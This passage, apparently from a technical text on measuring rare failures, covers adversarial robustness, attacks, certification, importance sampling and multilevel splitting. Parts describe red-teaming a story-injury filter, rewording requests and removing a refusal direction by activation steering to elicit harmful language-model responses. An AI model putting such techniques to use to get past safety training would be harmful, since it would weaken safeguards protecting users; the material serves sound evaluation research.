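The table also shows that a classifier with a lower error rate than another can have closer errors. The ordinary network makes half as many errors as the adversarially trained one, but the attack found errors almost four times closer for the ordinary network. The two half-spaces are a more extreme case, with errors in the last row a hundred times rarer than those in the row above and almost eighty times closer. A developer who chose by test error alone would pick the less robust classifier in both comparisons.

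The comparison between the two half-spaces is exact because the distance to a flat cut has a simple formula. The figure of 5.0, for a network that Mądry and colleagues trained, is less certain because it comes from an attack. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true mean distance to be somewhat smaller.

There is reason for caution with this network, because Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) found in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer did anything. Those three only rescale the pixels and cut off values below a threshold. The cutoff protects the network from small changes below the threshold, but it also leaves an attack with no gradient to follow. Ford and colleagues found that the same network was no better than an ordinary one under random noise, unlike the adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. Galloway and colleagues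 could also make it fail by brightening or darkening the whole picture, a change that an undefended network handled better.

An experiment by Galloway and colleagues avoids the problem of weak attacks because it used linear classifiers, for which one step of the fast gradient sign method is the worst possible change of its size. The classifiers were trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with weights stored at different levels of precision. The one with the highest test accuracy, 97.0%, was right on only 18.8% of pictures when the attack could change each pixel by 0.1. Another, with a test accuracy of 95.8%, was right on 84.8% under the same attack. The first had gone through adversarial training and the second had not, so adversarial training does not guarantee higher accuracy under attack.

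### A filter for injurious text

Text has no natural measure of distance like the one between two pictures, but researchers can measure how long people take to find an error. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* with a classifier that filters fiction. A language model receives three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, and the classifier has to reject any new sentence in which a character is injured. The researchers treated each injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

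They compared four versions of the classifier. The baseline learned from labelled story excerpts only. The later versions added, one after another, three kinds of adversarial example:

1. Hired writers produced injurious passages that the classifier accepted.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased those passages.
3. The writers used a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

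Ziegler and colleagues trained all four versions on the same number of excerpts, 166,210, so the later ones had no advantage from extra data. They set every version to reject any passage with an injury score above about 0.2%, a threshold so low that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages. Human raters still found the filtered stories almost as good as unfiltered ones.

For the random test, people labelled 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. Three of the classifiers missed 2 of these and one missed 3. Two misses in 2,447 give a 95% upper bound of 0.26% on the rate of missed injuries, and three give 0.32%. The lower limit for two misses is about 0.015%, so one of these classifiers could be several times as reliable as another, and this test would not be large enough to show it. The test would need about 2 million labelled passages, roughly 20 times as many,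 to have an 80% chance of detecting that one classifier missed half as many injuries as another.

The search results were much easier to tell apart. The writers attacked the baseline and the final version, both with and without the tool.

| Classifier | Average time to find a failure with the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 20 minutes (16 to 24) |
| After all the adversarial training | 26 minutes (24 to 29) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |

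The brackets give 95% confidence intervals, which do not overlap in either column. Adversarial training therefore made failures about twice as hard to find, although the random test showed no difference between the two classifiers.

Even after that training, searching for misses was far quicker than random sampling. In the random test, the final version missed one injury for every 50,000 passages. Someone reading one passage every ten seconds would need about 140 hours to find a miss, while a writer with the tool needed 26 minutes.

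The passages that fooled the final version also fooled the earlier ones almost as often, so most of its remaining failures were probably old ones that training had not removed. These failures also tended to be milder. In a sample of ten, the baseline's worst failure involved a character who had lost a hand, while the final version's worst failure only implied that someone's father had died.

Search time depends on the searchers as well as the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues note that the hired writers often settled for borderline cases, especially against the more robust versions. When members of the research team used the same tool with different strategies, they found that the classifiers accepted some passages with direct and obvious injuries.

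## Adversarial robustness as a measured quantity

After adversarial training, writers needed twice as long to get an injury past the text filter, although the random test had shown no difference. Errors were too rare for the testers to compare the filter before and after training by counting them, but they could still measure how long writers took to find one.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that random testing can miss rare failures, which is a reason to attack a classifier even if nobody wants to harm it. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random cases. A test of a million cases has just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system will almost certainly get the same result as one that never fails. A deliberate search might find the failure. If a powerful search finds none, they regard that as strong evidence that chance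 won't produce one either.

### Distances in place of zeros

A test with no errors records a 0 for every input, while a search for errors starting from the same inputs gives a distance for each one, and these distances have an average and a spread.

Two hypothetical classifiers for the concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, A and B, each misclassify a single cap of the inner sphere. A random inner point falls in A's cap with probability 10⁻⁹ and in B's with probability 10⁻¹², so A's error rate on inner points is a thousand times B's. Even A has a 99% chance of classifying all of 10 million random inner points correctly.

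Suppose a tester searches for the nearest error from each of 100 random points. The distances average about 0.266 for A and 0.311 for B, with a standard deviation of about 0.045 for each. The standard error of each average is 0.045/√100 = 0.0045, and the standard error of the difference between them is 0.0045 × √2, or about 0.006. The difference is 0.045, about seven times its standard error. A tester who only counted errors would need three billion points for a 95% chance of seeing at least one from A.

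Gilmer and colleagues relied on this advantage. When their networks became so accurate that a million samples were too few to estimate an error rate, they kept tracking the mean distance from 100 starting points to an error. The distances for a given network also varied little, so the standard error was small.

### Distance, robust accuracy and search time

The mean distance to the nearest error, d(E), is the most direct measure. A tester runs an attack from each of n inputs, records the length of the smallest change that causes an error, and averages these distances. An input the classifier already gets wrong counts as 0. The standard error is the standard deviation of the distances divided by √n.

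Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that have no error within a distance ε, chosen in advance. To estimate it, a tester attacks each correctly classified input within that distance and counts the inputs for which the attack fails. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points.

Głuch and Urbanke define adversarial risk as the probability that a random input has an error within ε. Adversarial risk equals the true error rate at ε = 0 and never falls as ε grows. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the adversarial risk, and d(E), the mean distance to the nearest error, is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. For example, if the nearest errors to four pictures are at distances 0, 1, 2 and 5, the mean distance is 2, and robust accuracy is 50% at ε = 1.5 and 25% at ε = 3.

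A tester could instead look for the worst result on any input the distribution can produce. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is impractical. The tester would have to search the whole input space and already know the correct label everywhere. Near a labelled input, the tester can assume that a small change to the input doesn't change the label. The worst result would also be the same for every classifier that makes any error, so it couldn't be used to rank them.

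To measure search time fairly, Ziegler and colleagues gave each writer a randomly chosen classifier each day, without saying which one, and had the writers spend about the same total time on each classifier. If they had instead collected the same number of failures from each, a classifier could have looked stronger because slower writers happened to attack it. They also measured how often each classifier failed on a fixed collection of adversarial examples. This test takes less work to repeat, but it covers only the tricks that earlier writers thought of.

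### Attacks overstate robustness

An attack can miss the nearest error, so distances and robust accuracy measured with attacks can be too high but, apart from sampling noise, never too low. In the comparison of classifiers A and B, the two would look equal if the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error by 17% for A and not at all for B.

Uesato and colleagues point out that the error rate under a particular attack is a downward-biased estimate of the true adversarial risk. They call the gap between the two the classifier's "obscurity" to that attack. Attacking more inputs makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

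Because of this bias, many early papers overstated how well their defences worked. Some defences transformed or randomly altered each picture before classifying it, and others passed it through a very long chain of calculations. This left the gradients missing, random or too small to use, so attacks that relied on them failed to find errors that were still there. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on this effect, and better-adapted attacks defeated six of them completely and one partly. Uesato and colleagues retested an ImageNet defence that had kept 75% accuracy under attack and reduced its accuracy to 0%.

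A classifier's high confidence can also hide its errors from an attack, even if nobody intended it to. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) divided such a network's output scores by a constant. This changed none of its answers, but the same attack became much more successful, so the high robust accuracy before the division came from the attack's weakness.

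Athalye and colleagues list several signs of such a failure:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- An attack that can't see the weights does better than one that can.
- Random sampling near an input finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- The attack fails on some inputs even when it may change them without limit. It could then replace a panda with a wombat, so it should always succeed.

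A classifier can show none of these signs and still have errors that the attack misses. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to design new attacks against each defence, using full knowledge of how it works. They argue that standard attacks with default settings were tuned on older defences and may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### Standard attacks and current scores

Croce and Hein wanted a test that doesn't depend on the skill or effort of the person running it. Their AutoAttack combines two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, another gradient-based attack, and one that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail, so adding an attack can lower the robustness score but never raise it.

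AutoAttack was tested on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the difference was more than 10 percentage points. The choice of attack mattered even among versions of projected gradient descent. Across 43 classifiers, robust accuracy averaged 54.84% under a well-tuned standard version with the usual loss and 48.53% under one of the new versions.

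AutoAttack remains the usual standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

 

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every classifier with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a single defence. It aims to show the best known estimate of each classifier's accuracy under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained classifiers. Colour values run from 0 to 1.

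| Pictures | Permitted change | Classifiers | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total length | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% |

Classifiers without adversarial training do far worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy. The paper uses weaker attacks for its main comparison because AutoAttack left too little difference between classifiers. When almost every input has an error within ε, robust accuracy at that ε can be as uninformative as an error count of zero. Using a smaller ε or the mean distance makes the differences visible again.

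### Proofs that no error is nearby

Certified robustness requires a proof that no error exists within a given distance of an input, not just a failed search for one. An exact (or complete) method always determines whether such an error exists, while a conservative (or incomplete) method either proves that there is none or is inconclusive.

Exact verification is easiest to explain for ReLU networks, in which each unit either outputs zero or passes on its weighted sum unchanged. For any fixed choice of which units output zero, the network's output is a linear function of the picture, and finding the worst permitted change is a routine calculation. But if 30 units could each be in either state, there are more than a billion combinations. Verification programs rule out many combinations at once, but the work can still grow exponentially. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error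 is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had by then reached networks with about 100,000 units. Those networks had to be trained in a way that limited what they could learn. Researchers still compete on scale and speed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest in which the organisers run all the verification tools on standard hardware and compare them on both.

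Conservative methods handle larger networks by keeping less information. Many calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's value. Suppose two units both equal the brightness of one pixel, which can vary from 0.4 to 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks each range separately gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width builds up over many layers, so the method may fail to certify an input that has no error nearby.

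Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and for which there is a proof that no error lies within ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while the attack-based figure is an upper bound. If a verifier certifies 60% of test pictures and an attack fails on 70%, the classifier's robust accuracy on those pictures is between 60% and 70%, because 10% were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

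Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, report that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They estimate that no classifier could exceed 67.49%, because some pictures could belong to more than one class and the permitted changes to a picture increase this overlap. RobustBench's best score, measured by attacking classifiers, is already 75.28%. Either the attacks miss many errors or the estimated ceiling is too low, unless different limits on the permitted change explain the gap.

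### Randomized smoothing

One certification method uses the zero-error bound itself. Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a new, smoothed one. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and returns the class that the base classifier gives most often to such noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues certify a picture as follows:

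1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, for example "panda".
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many are also labelled "panda".
3. Compute a lower confidence bound, p, on the probability of that label, with α = 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the smoothed classifier answers "panda" for every picture within a straight-line distance R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no certificate.

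If all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is α^(1/n), or 0.99993. This is 1 minus the zero-error bound for a test in which an "error" is any other label. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the certified radius is 3.8σ. Larger samples help slowly:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Upper bound on other labels | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 3.20σ |
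| 100,000 | 0.0069% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00069% | 4.35σ |

The copies don't all have to agree. If 1% of 100,000 copies get another label, the certified radius is still about 2.3σ.

A random sample normally supports no claim about the worst case, but here the evaluator chooses the noise. The copies are therefore independent and come from exactly the distribution the theorem requires, so two common reasons for the 3/n bound to fail don't apply. The evaluator also doesn't need correct labels for the copies, since they only check whether the classifier gives the copies the same answer.

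The theorem then extends the result to every nearby picture. Suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it but still overlaps the old cloud, so the share labelled "panda" can fall only so far. Cohen and colleagues prove that it falls most when the base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the new share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

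which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With p at 0.99993, a move of 2σ in the worst direction still leaves at least 96% of the copies labelled "panda". The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier, which can be a network of any size.

The formula for R is the one Ford and colleagues used to convert the error rate under noise into an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. For an ordinary classifier, that estimate is reliable only if the boundary is nearly flat, because a tiny region of error can lie close to a picture even when few of the noisy copies land in it. Such a region doesn't change the smoothed classifier's answer, because the correctly labelled copies outvote those few.

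Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false, because the sample of noise may be unrepresentative. The radius also has a ceiling. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, no picture can get a certificate beyond 0.95, even if the classifier is robust much farther out. More noise raises the ceiling but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues obtained these results with the best noise level for each radius:

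| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A change of length 1.0 can turn one colour value from black to white or shift 1,000 values by 8/255 each. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Classifying one with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the vote was too close for a reliable answer on 12% of pictures.

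An error-free test of the base classifier doesn't show that the smoothed classifier is accurate. Głuch and Urbanke give an example with two discs of radius 1, centred 4 apart. The base classifier answers "left" inside the left disc and "right" everywhere else, so it makes no errors on points from the discs. With noise of standard deviation 1.5, only 20% of the noisy copies of the left disc's centre land inside that disc, so the smoothed classifier answers "right" there, as it does everywhere else. It is perfectly stable but wrong half of the time. Developers therefore have to test the smoothed classifier's accuracy separately.

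### Objections to robustness as a target

Critics doubt that tiny changes to pictures are a realistic threat. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker to which they apply. Many attackers have no reason to keep changes small. Someone writing a malicious program, for example, only needs it to keep working. Carlini and colleagues agree that a classifier can withstand small changes and still fail against realistic attacks, but they reply that one that can't withstand small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. If so, testing with small changes can give a reason to distrust a classifier that faces attackers, but not a reason to trust it. The objection matters less when comparing classifiers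 that both made no errors on a test, since that comparison doesn't depend on an attacker.

A more serious problem is that robustness does not give a failure rate for ordinary use. On the spheres, a proved distance to the nearest error limits the error rate, but no such theorem is known for photographs, and on MNIST the classifier with fewer errors had closer ones. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong on 6.4% of unaltered pictures, about 13 times the 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that difference comes from the design of the networks, but robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

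Carlini and colleagues' argument that a failed attack is evidence against random failures applies only to the kinds of change the attack could make. The adversarially trained MNIST network had no advantage under random noise. A foggy lens or a new camera can also alter a picture far more than any ε in the table of scores allows.

The choice of distance is also partly arbitrary. A change of 8/255 in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the limit of 0.5 in the leaderboard's other CIFAR-10 ranking. Neither limit is based on measurements of what attackers do. The choice can also reverse a ranking. If one classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% at 1/255 and 20% at 8/255, and another has 75% and 50%, the first ranks higher at 1/255 and the second at 8/255.

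Testers can reduce this problem by reporting more than one figure. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives results at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes software that also measures the size of a change in different ways, such as by the largest change to any value or by the total length, to expose failures that a single measure would miss. The choice of figure hardly matters if one classifier does better on all of them, but if the ranking varies, someone has to decide which changes matter for the intended use.

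An attack may also find no errors, as happened on the spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. The rule of three then gives an upper limit only on how often that particular attack would succeed. Failed searches likewise give only a lower limit on the average search time. If writers search for 90 hours without success, and successes would come at a steady average rate, the 95% lower limit is 30 hours. The true average could still be 40 hours or 40,000.

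When an attack finds no errors, a tester can often allow larger changes until it finds one. This works only if the changes don't alter the correct label, and it wasn't an option on the spheres, where the attack could already move anywhere on the surface. Exact verification can determine whether each input it covers has an error within ε, but those inputs are still a sample. If a verifier proves that none of 500 random test pictures has an error within ε, up to 0.6% of new pictures could still have one, at 95% confidence.

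### Which measure suits which decision

The mean distance is usually the most sensitive measure for choosing between two versions of a classifier that both made no errors on a test. The developers should search from the same inputs with the same attacks, and check that neither version makes the attacks fail without being more robust. If the two versions have equally good error bounds, a larger mean distance is a reason to prefer one, but it doesn't show that this version will make fewer errors in ordinary use.

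Robust accuracy is the better measure when the situation limits how much an input can change. For example, a company might know that an attacker can alter stored pictures only slightly before an automatic check detects the change. The company can reject a classifier for a low attack-based score, because every successful attack is a proven error. To approve a classifier, it needs certified accuracy at that limit, or has to accept the risk that a better attack exists.

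For text filters and malware detectors, where attackers can change almost anything, the effort needed to find an error matters more than the error's distance from the original input. If skilled searchers need 26 minutes to fool a filter and a success is worth a day's wages to an attacker, the filter won't deter attackers. The measured effort is useful only if the searchers are at least as skilled and well equipped as the likely attackers.

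An insurer who wants to know how many claims to expect from ordinary use needs the classifier's error rate. A test with no errors on 10,000 representative inputs, which puts an upper bound of 0.03% on that rate, is more useful for this purpose than any robustness score.

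## Estimating error rates too small to sample

A test with no errors on 10,000 inputs gives only an upper bound on the error rate, which isn't enough for an insurer to set a premium. The true rate could be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10 million, and the first would lead to 2,000 times as many claims. To tell the two apart by plain sampling, a tester has to keep testing until errors appear and then count them.

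If the true error rate, p, is small, the number of errors in a test of n random inputs has a mean of np and a standard deviation of about √(np), so the relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). Reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 observed errors, whatever the value of p. If p is 10⁻⁶, the test needs about 10⁸ labelled inputs.

Testers need far fewer test cases if they know something about where errors occur. But if that knowledge is incomplete, their estimate of the error rate can be much too low and still look precise.

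### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, called the proposal, and then corrects for having done so. If an input x has probability P(x) in ordinary use and Q(x) under the proposal, its weight is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)·c(xᵢ)

where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failure that ordinary use can produce.

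Suppose again that 0.1% of the zoo's pictures were taken at night, and that the panda classifier gets one in five of those wrong and all the others right. Its true error rate is 0.02%, and a random test of 1,000 pictures has an 82% chance of showing no errors. If the tester instead draws half of the 1,000 pictures from those taken at night, each night picture is 500 times as common as in ordinary use, so its weight is 0.002. The classifier will get about 100 of the 1,000 pictures wrong, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. The relative error of this estimate is about 9.5%, which plain sampling would need about 550,000 pictures to match.

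Suppose the classifier also gets one in 1,000 daytime pictures wrong, perhaps because of fog. The true error rate is then 0.12%. The test contains only about 500 daytime pictures, so there is a 61% chance that it includes none of these errors. In that case the tester reports 0.02% again, with the same apparent precision, although the true rate is six times as high. The estimate is still correct on average, because a single daytime error has a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate to about 0.22%.

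The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as they occur in ordinary use. Every sample would then have a weight equal to the true failure rate, so one sample would be enough. To build this proposal, testers would need to know all the failures and their total probability in advance, so in practice they look for an approximation.

### A predictor trained on weaker agents

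Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, built such an approximation for agents, programs that choose a series of actions. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid body and had to keep it standing. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell only once in about 110,000 episodes, which is far too rarely for anyone to learn from its falls which starting positions are dangerous. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, so the method learns from those:

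1. During training, record each starting position, the stage of training and whether the agent fell.
2. Train a network on these records to predict f(x), the probability of a fall from starting position x.
3. Draw random starting positions and keep each one with probability √f(x). This is cheap, because the agent doesn't have to run.
4. Run the finished agent from the positions kept, and give each fall a weight proportional to 1/√f(x).

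The square root appears because a fall depends on chance as well as on the position. Uesato and colleagues prove that this choice minimizes the estimate's variance when the predictor is perfect. A predictor trained on weak agents will overstate the finished agent's risk, but this does no harm if it does so by the same factor for every position, because the factor cancels out in the weights.

They tested the method on the humanoid and on a simulated car that had to avoid walls. To find a single failure, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. They estimated the failure rate with the weighted method and counted how many episodes it took to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

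| Task | Finding one failure, random | Finding one failure, predictor | Estimating the rate, random | Estimating the rate, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five agents. For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a failure by a factor of 3,100, but it reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. A search for one failure can go straight to the most dangerous starting position, while an estimate of the rate has to cover all the ways the humanoid can fall.

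The method could also rank agents that plain testing couldn't distinguish. Of 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, 36 never fell during a random evaluation, so a developer would have had no basis for choosing among them. Choosing by the weighted estimates gave an agent more than three times as reliable as the one expected from plain testing.

All this depends on weaker agents failing in similar ways to the finished one. If the finished agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may give the starting positions that cause it almost no chance of being tested. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate will then often be too low. Similarly, the simpler method of replaying starting positions that had caused falls in training found no failures in one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those positions but still fell from others. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues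 suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor and using the plain estimate if it turns up several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it can't reveal a new kind of failure that is too rare for plain sampling to find.

### Harmful responses from a steered model

A language model usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so even a single request has a failure rate. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the study of rare outputs as "in its infancy". In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 requests for harmful help to five open models trained to refuse such requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random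 and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

To estimate these rates with fewer samples, the tester uses an unsafe copy of the model as the proposal. The tester compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and takes the difference as a direction associated with refusal. Partly removing this direction while the model runs, a technique called activation steering, makes it more likely to give harmful answers. The tester samples responses from the steered copy, has a second model judge them, and weights each harmful response by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would.

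These weights can vary widely because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Suppose the steered copy makes every token 2% more likely in one response and 2% less likely in another. If both are 200 tokens long, the second counts about 3,000 times as much as the first, so a few responses can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by using the steered copy to generate only the beginning of each response and the original model to generate the rest. If the copy generated only 20 tokens, the second response would count 2.2 times as much. They also mix the two models' probabilities, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the steering, the mixture and the point at which to switch.

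With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, at which 500 plain samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time. Overall, it matched estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison is weakest for the rarest responses, because the reference estimates came from only 10,000 plain samples per request. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, those would contain one harmful response on average, and the comparison left out requests for which they contained none. Some of the method's estimates were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low for those samples to check.

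An accurate rate for one request can also be a poor guide to the rate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful response from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. In plain sampling, the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful responses after fewer attempts.

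The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. It also assumes that the steered copy produces the same kinds of harmful response as the original. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They set up several methods to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces highly toxic text, then widened the definition to include milder toxicity and reused the same samples. On the original definition, the method of Angell and colleagues was off by about 3%. On the widest definition, it estimated a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, while the reference rate was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, because the steered copy had concentrated on the highly toxic stories it was built to find and had produced too few of the milder ones.

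Liu and colleagues, who propose a rival method, also repeated the test with harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run. In three categories of harm, the average of five runs was off by 31%, 44% and 129%. The reference rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that plain sampling would have done better. Five plain runs of the same size would typically average within about 9%, 7% and 28% of the true rates. Importance sampling is most useful for much rarer failures, where plain sampling usually finds none, but its accuracy is also hardest to check for those failures.

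### Splitting a rare failure into steps

A tester who doesn't know where failures are can still approach them gradually if there is a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing. For an image classifier, the score s can be the highest output for any wrong class minus the output for the correct class, so that s is negative for a correct answer and at least zero for an error. The tester chooses rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. Every input that passes one level has also passed all the lower ones, so the events are nested, and the error rate is a product of conditional probabilities:

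P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1})

If there are six levels and a tenth of the inputs at each level reach the next, the error rate is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. With N independent samples at each level, the squared relative error of each factor is 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N. The squared errors add up, so with 10,000 samples per level the relative error of the product is √(6 × 9/10,000), or about 7%. That takes 60,000 samples in total, while plain sampling would need about 185 million for the same accuracy.

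| Error rate | Plain samples for 10% relative error | Samples with levels of 0.1, ideal case |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1 million | 14,400 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 million | 32,400 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 72,900 |

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces this method, known as multilevel splitting, to Kahn and Harris in 1951 and mentions its use on self-driving software. Engineers have long used a version called subset simulation to estimate how often structures fail, according to *SCARCE* (2026).

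Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. One of their uses is to estimate what share of the small changes to a picture make a classifier wrong. With levels of 0.1, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw N random changes to the picture and score each one.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
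3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy through a series of small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the current level. The acceptance rule also keeps the copies distributed as the original random changes would be above that level.
5. Score the new set and repeat until the level reaches zero.

The 7% figure assumes that the samples at each level are independent, but copies of the same survivor start out identical. If the random steps leave them so similar that three copies give only as much information as one independent sample, the relative error rises to about 13%. More steps make the copies less alike, but each step requires another run of the network.

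If the classifier has no errors within the permitted changes, the levels can keep rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero. The reported zero means only that the estimate, which has sampling error, was below the minimum.

The score also has to rise as inputs get closer to each important kind of failure. Suppose a classifier has gradual errors, with a total probability of 10⁻⁶, and scores rise steadily as inputs approach them. It also has abrupt errors, with a total probability of 10⁻⁵, surrounded by inputs that the classifier gets right with ordinary confidence. The first 10,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of including an abrupt error. If they include none, small steps from the surviving samples are unlikely to reach one later, because they would have to pass through low-scoring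 inputs, which the procedure rejects. The tester would then report an error rate of about 10⁻⁶, when the true rate is 11 times as high.

Some tests provide no useful score. Uesato and colleagues rejected splitting for their agents because their tests recorded only whether the agent failed, so splitting had no intermediate levels to use.

### Splitting over prompts and unfinished responses

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often a prompt makes a language model give an extremely long or repetitive response. The score is the length of the response or the amount of repetition, so the method needs no access to the model's weights.

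They also need prompts that can change in small steps, which is hard to do with ordinary sentences. Their method generates each prompt from 200 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A fixed rule turns these numbers into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a separate model, the surrogate. Changing the numbers slightly gives a related prompt, and the bell curve determines each prompt's probability.

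Each run starts with 200 prompts and stops if at least 20 pass the target. Otherwise, it continues to 1,000 prompts. At each new level, it keeps the top 100 and generates 900 more from them. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran with high reasoning effort, the levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and the target was 20,000. The estimate was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, so about 335 of the last 1,000 responses reached the target. The run took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of plain samples would have contained about one such response on average.

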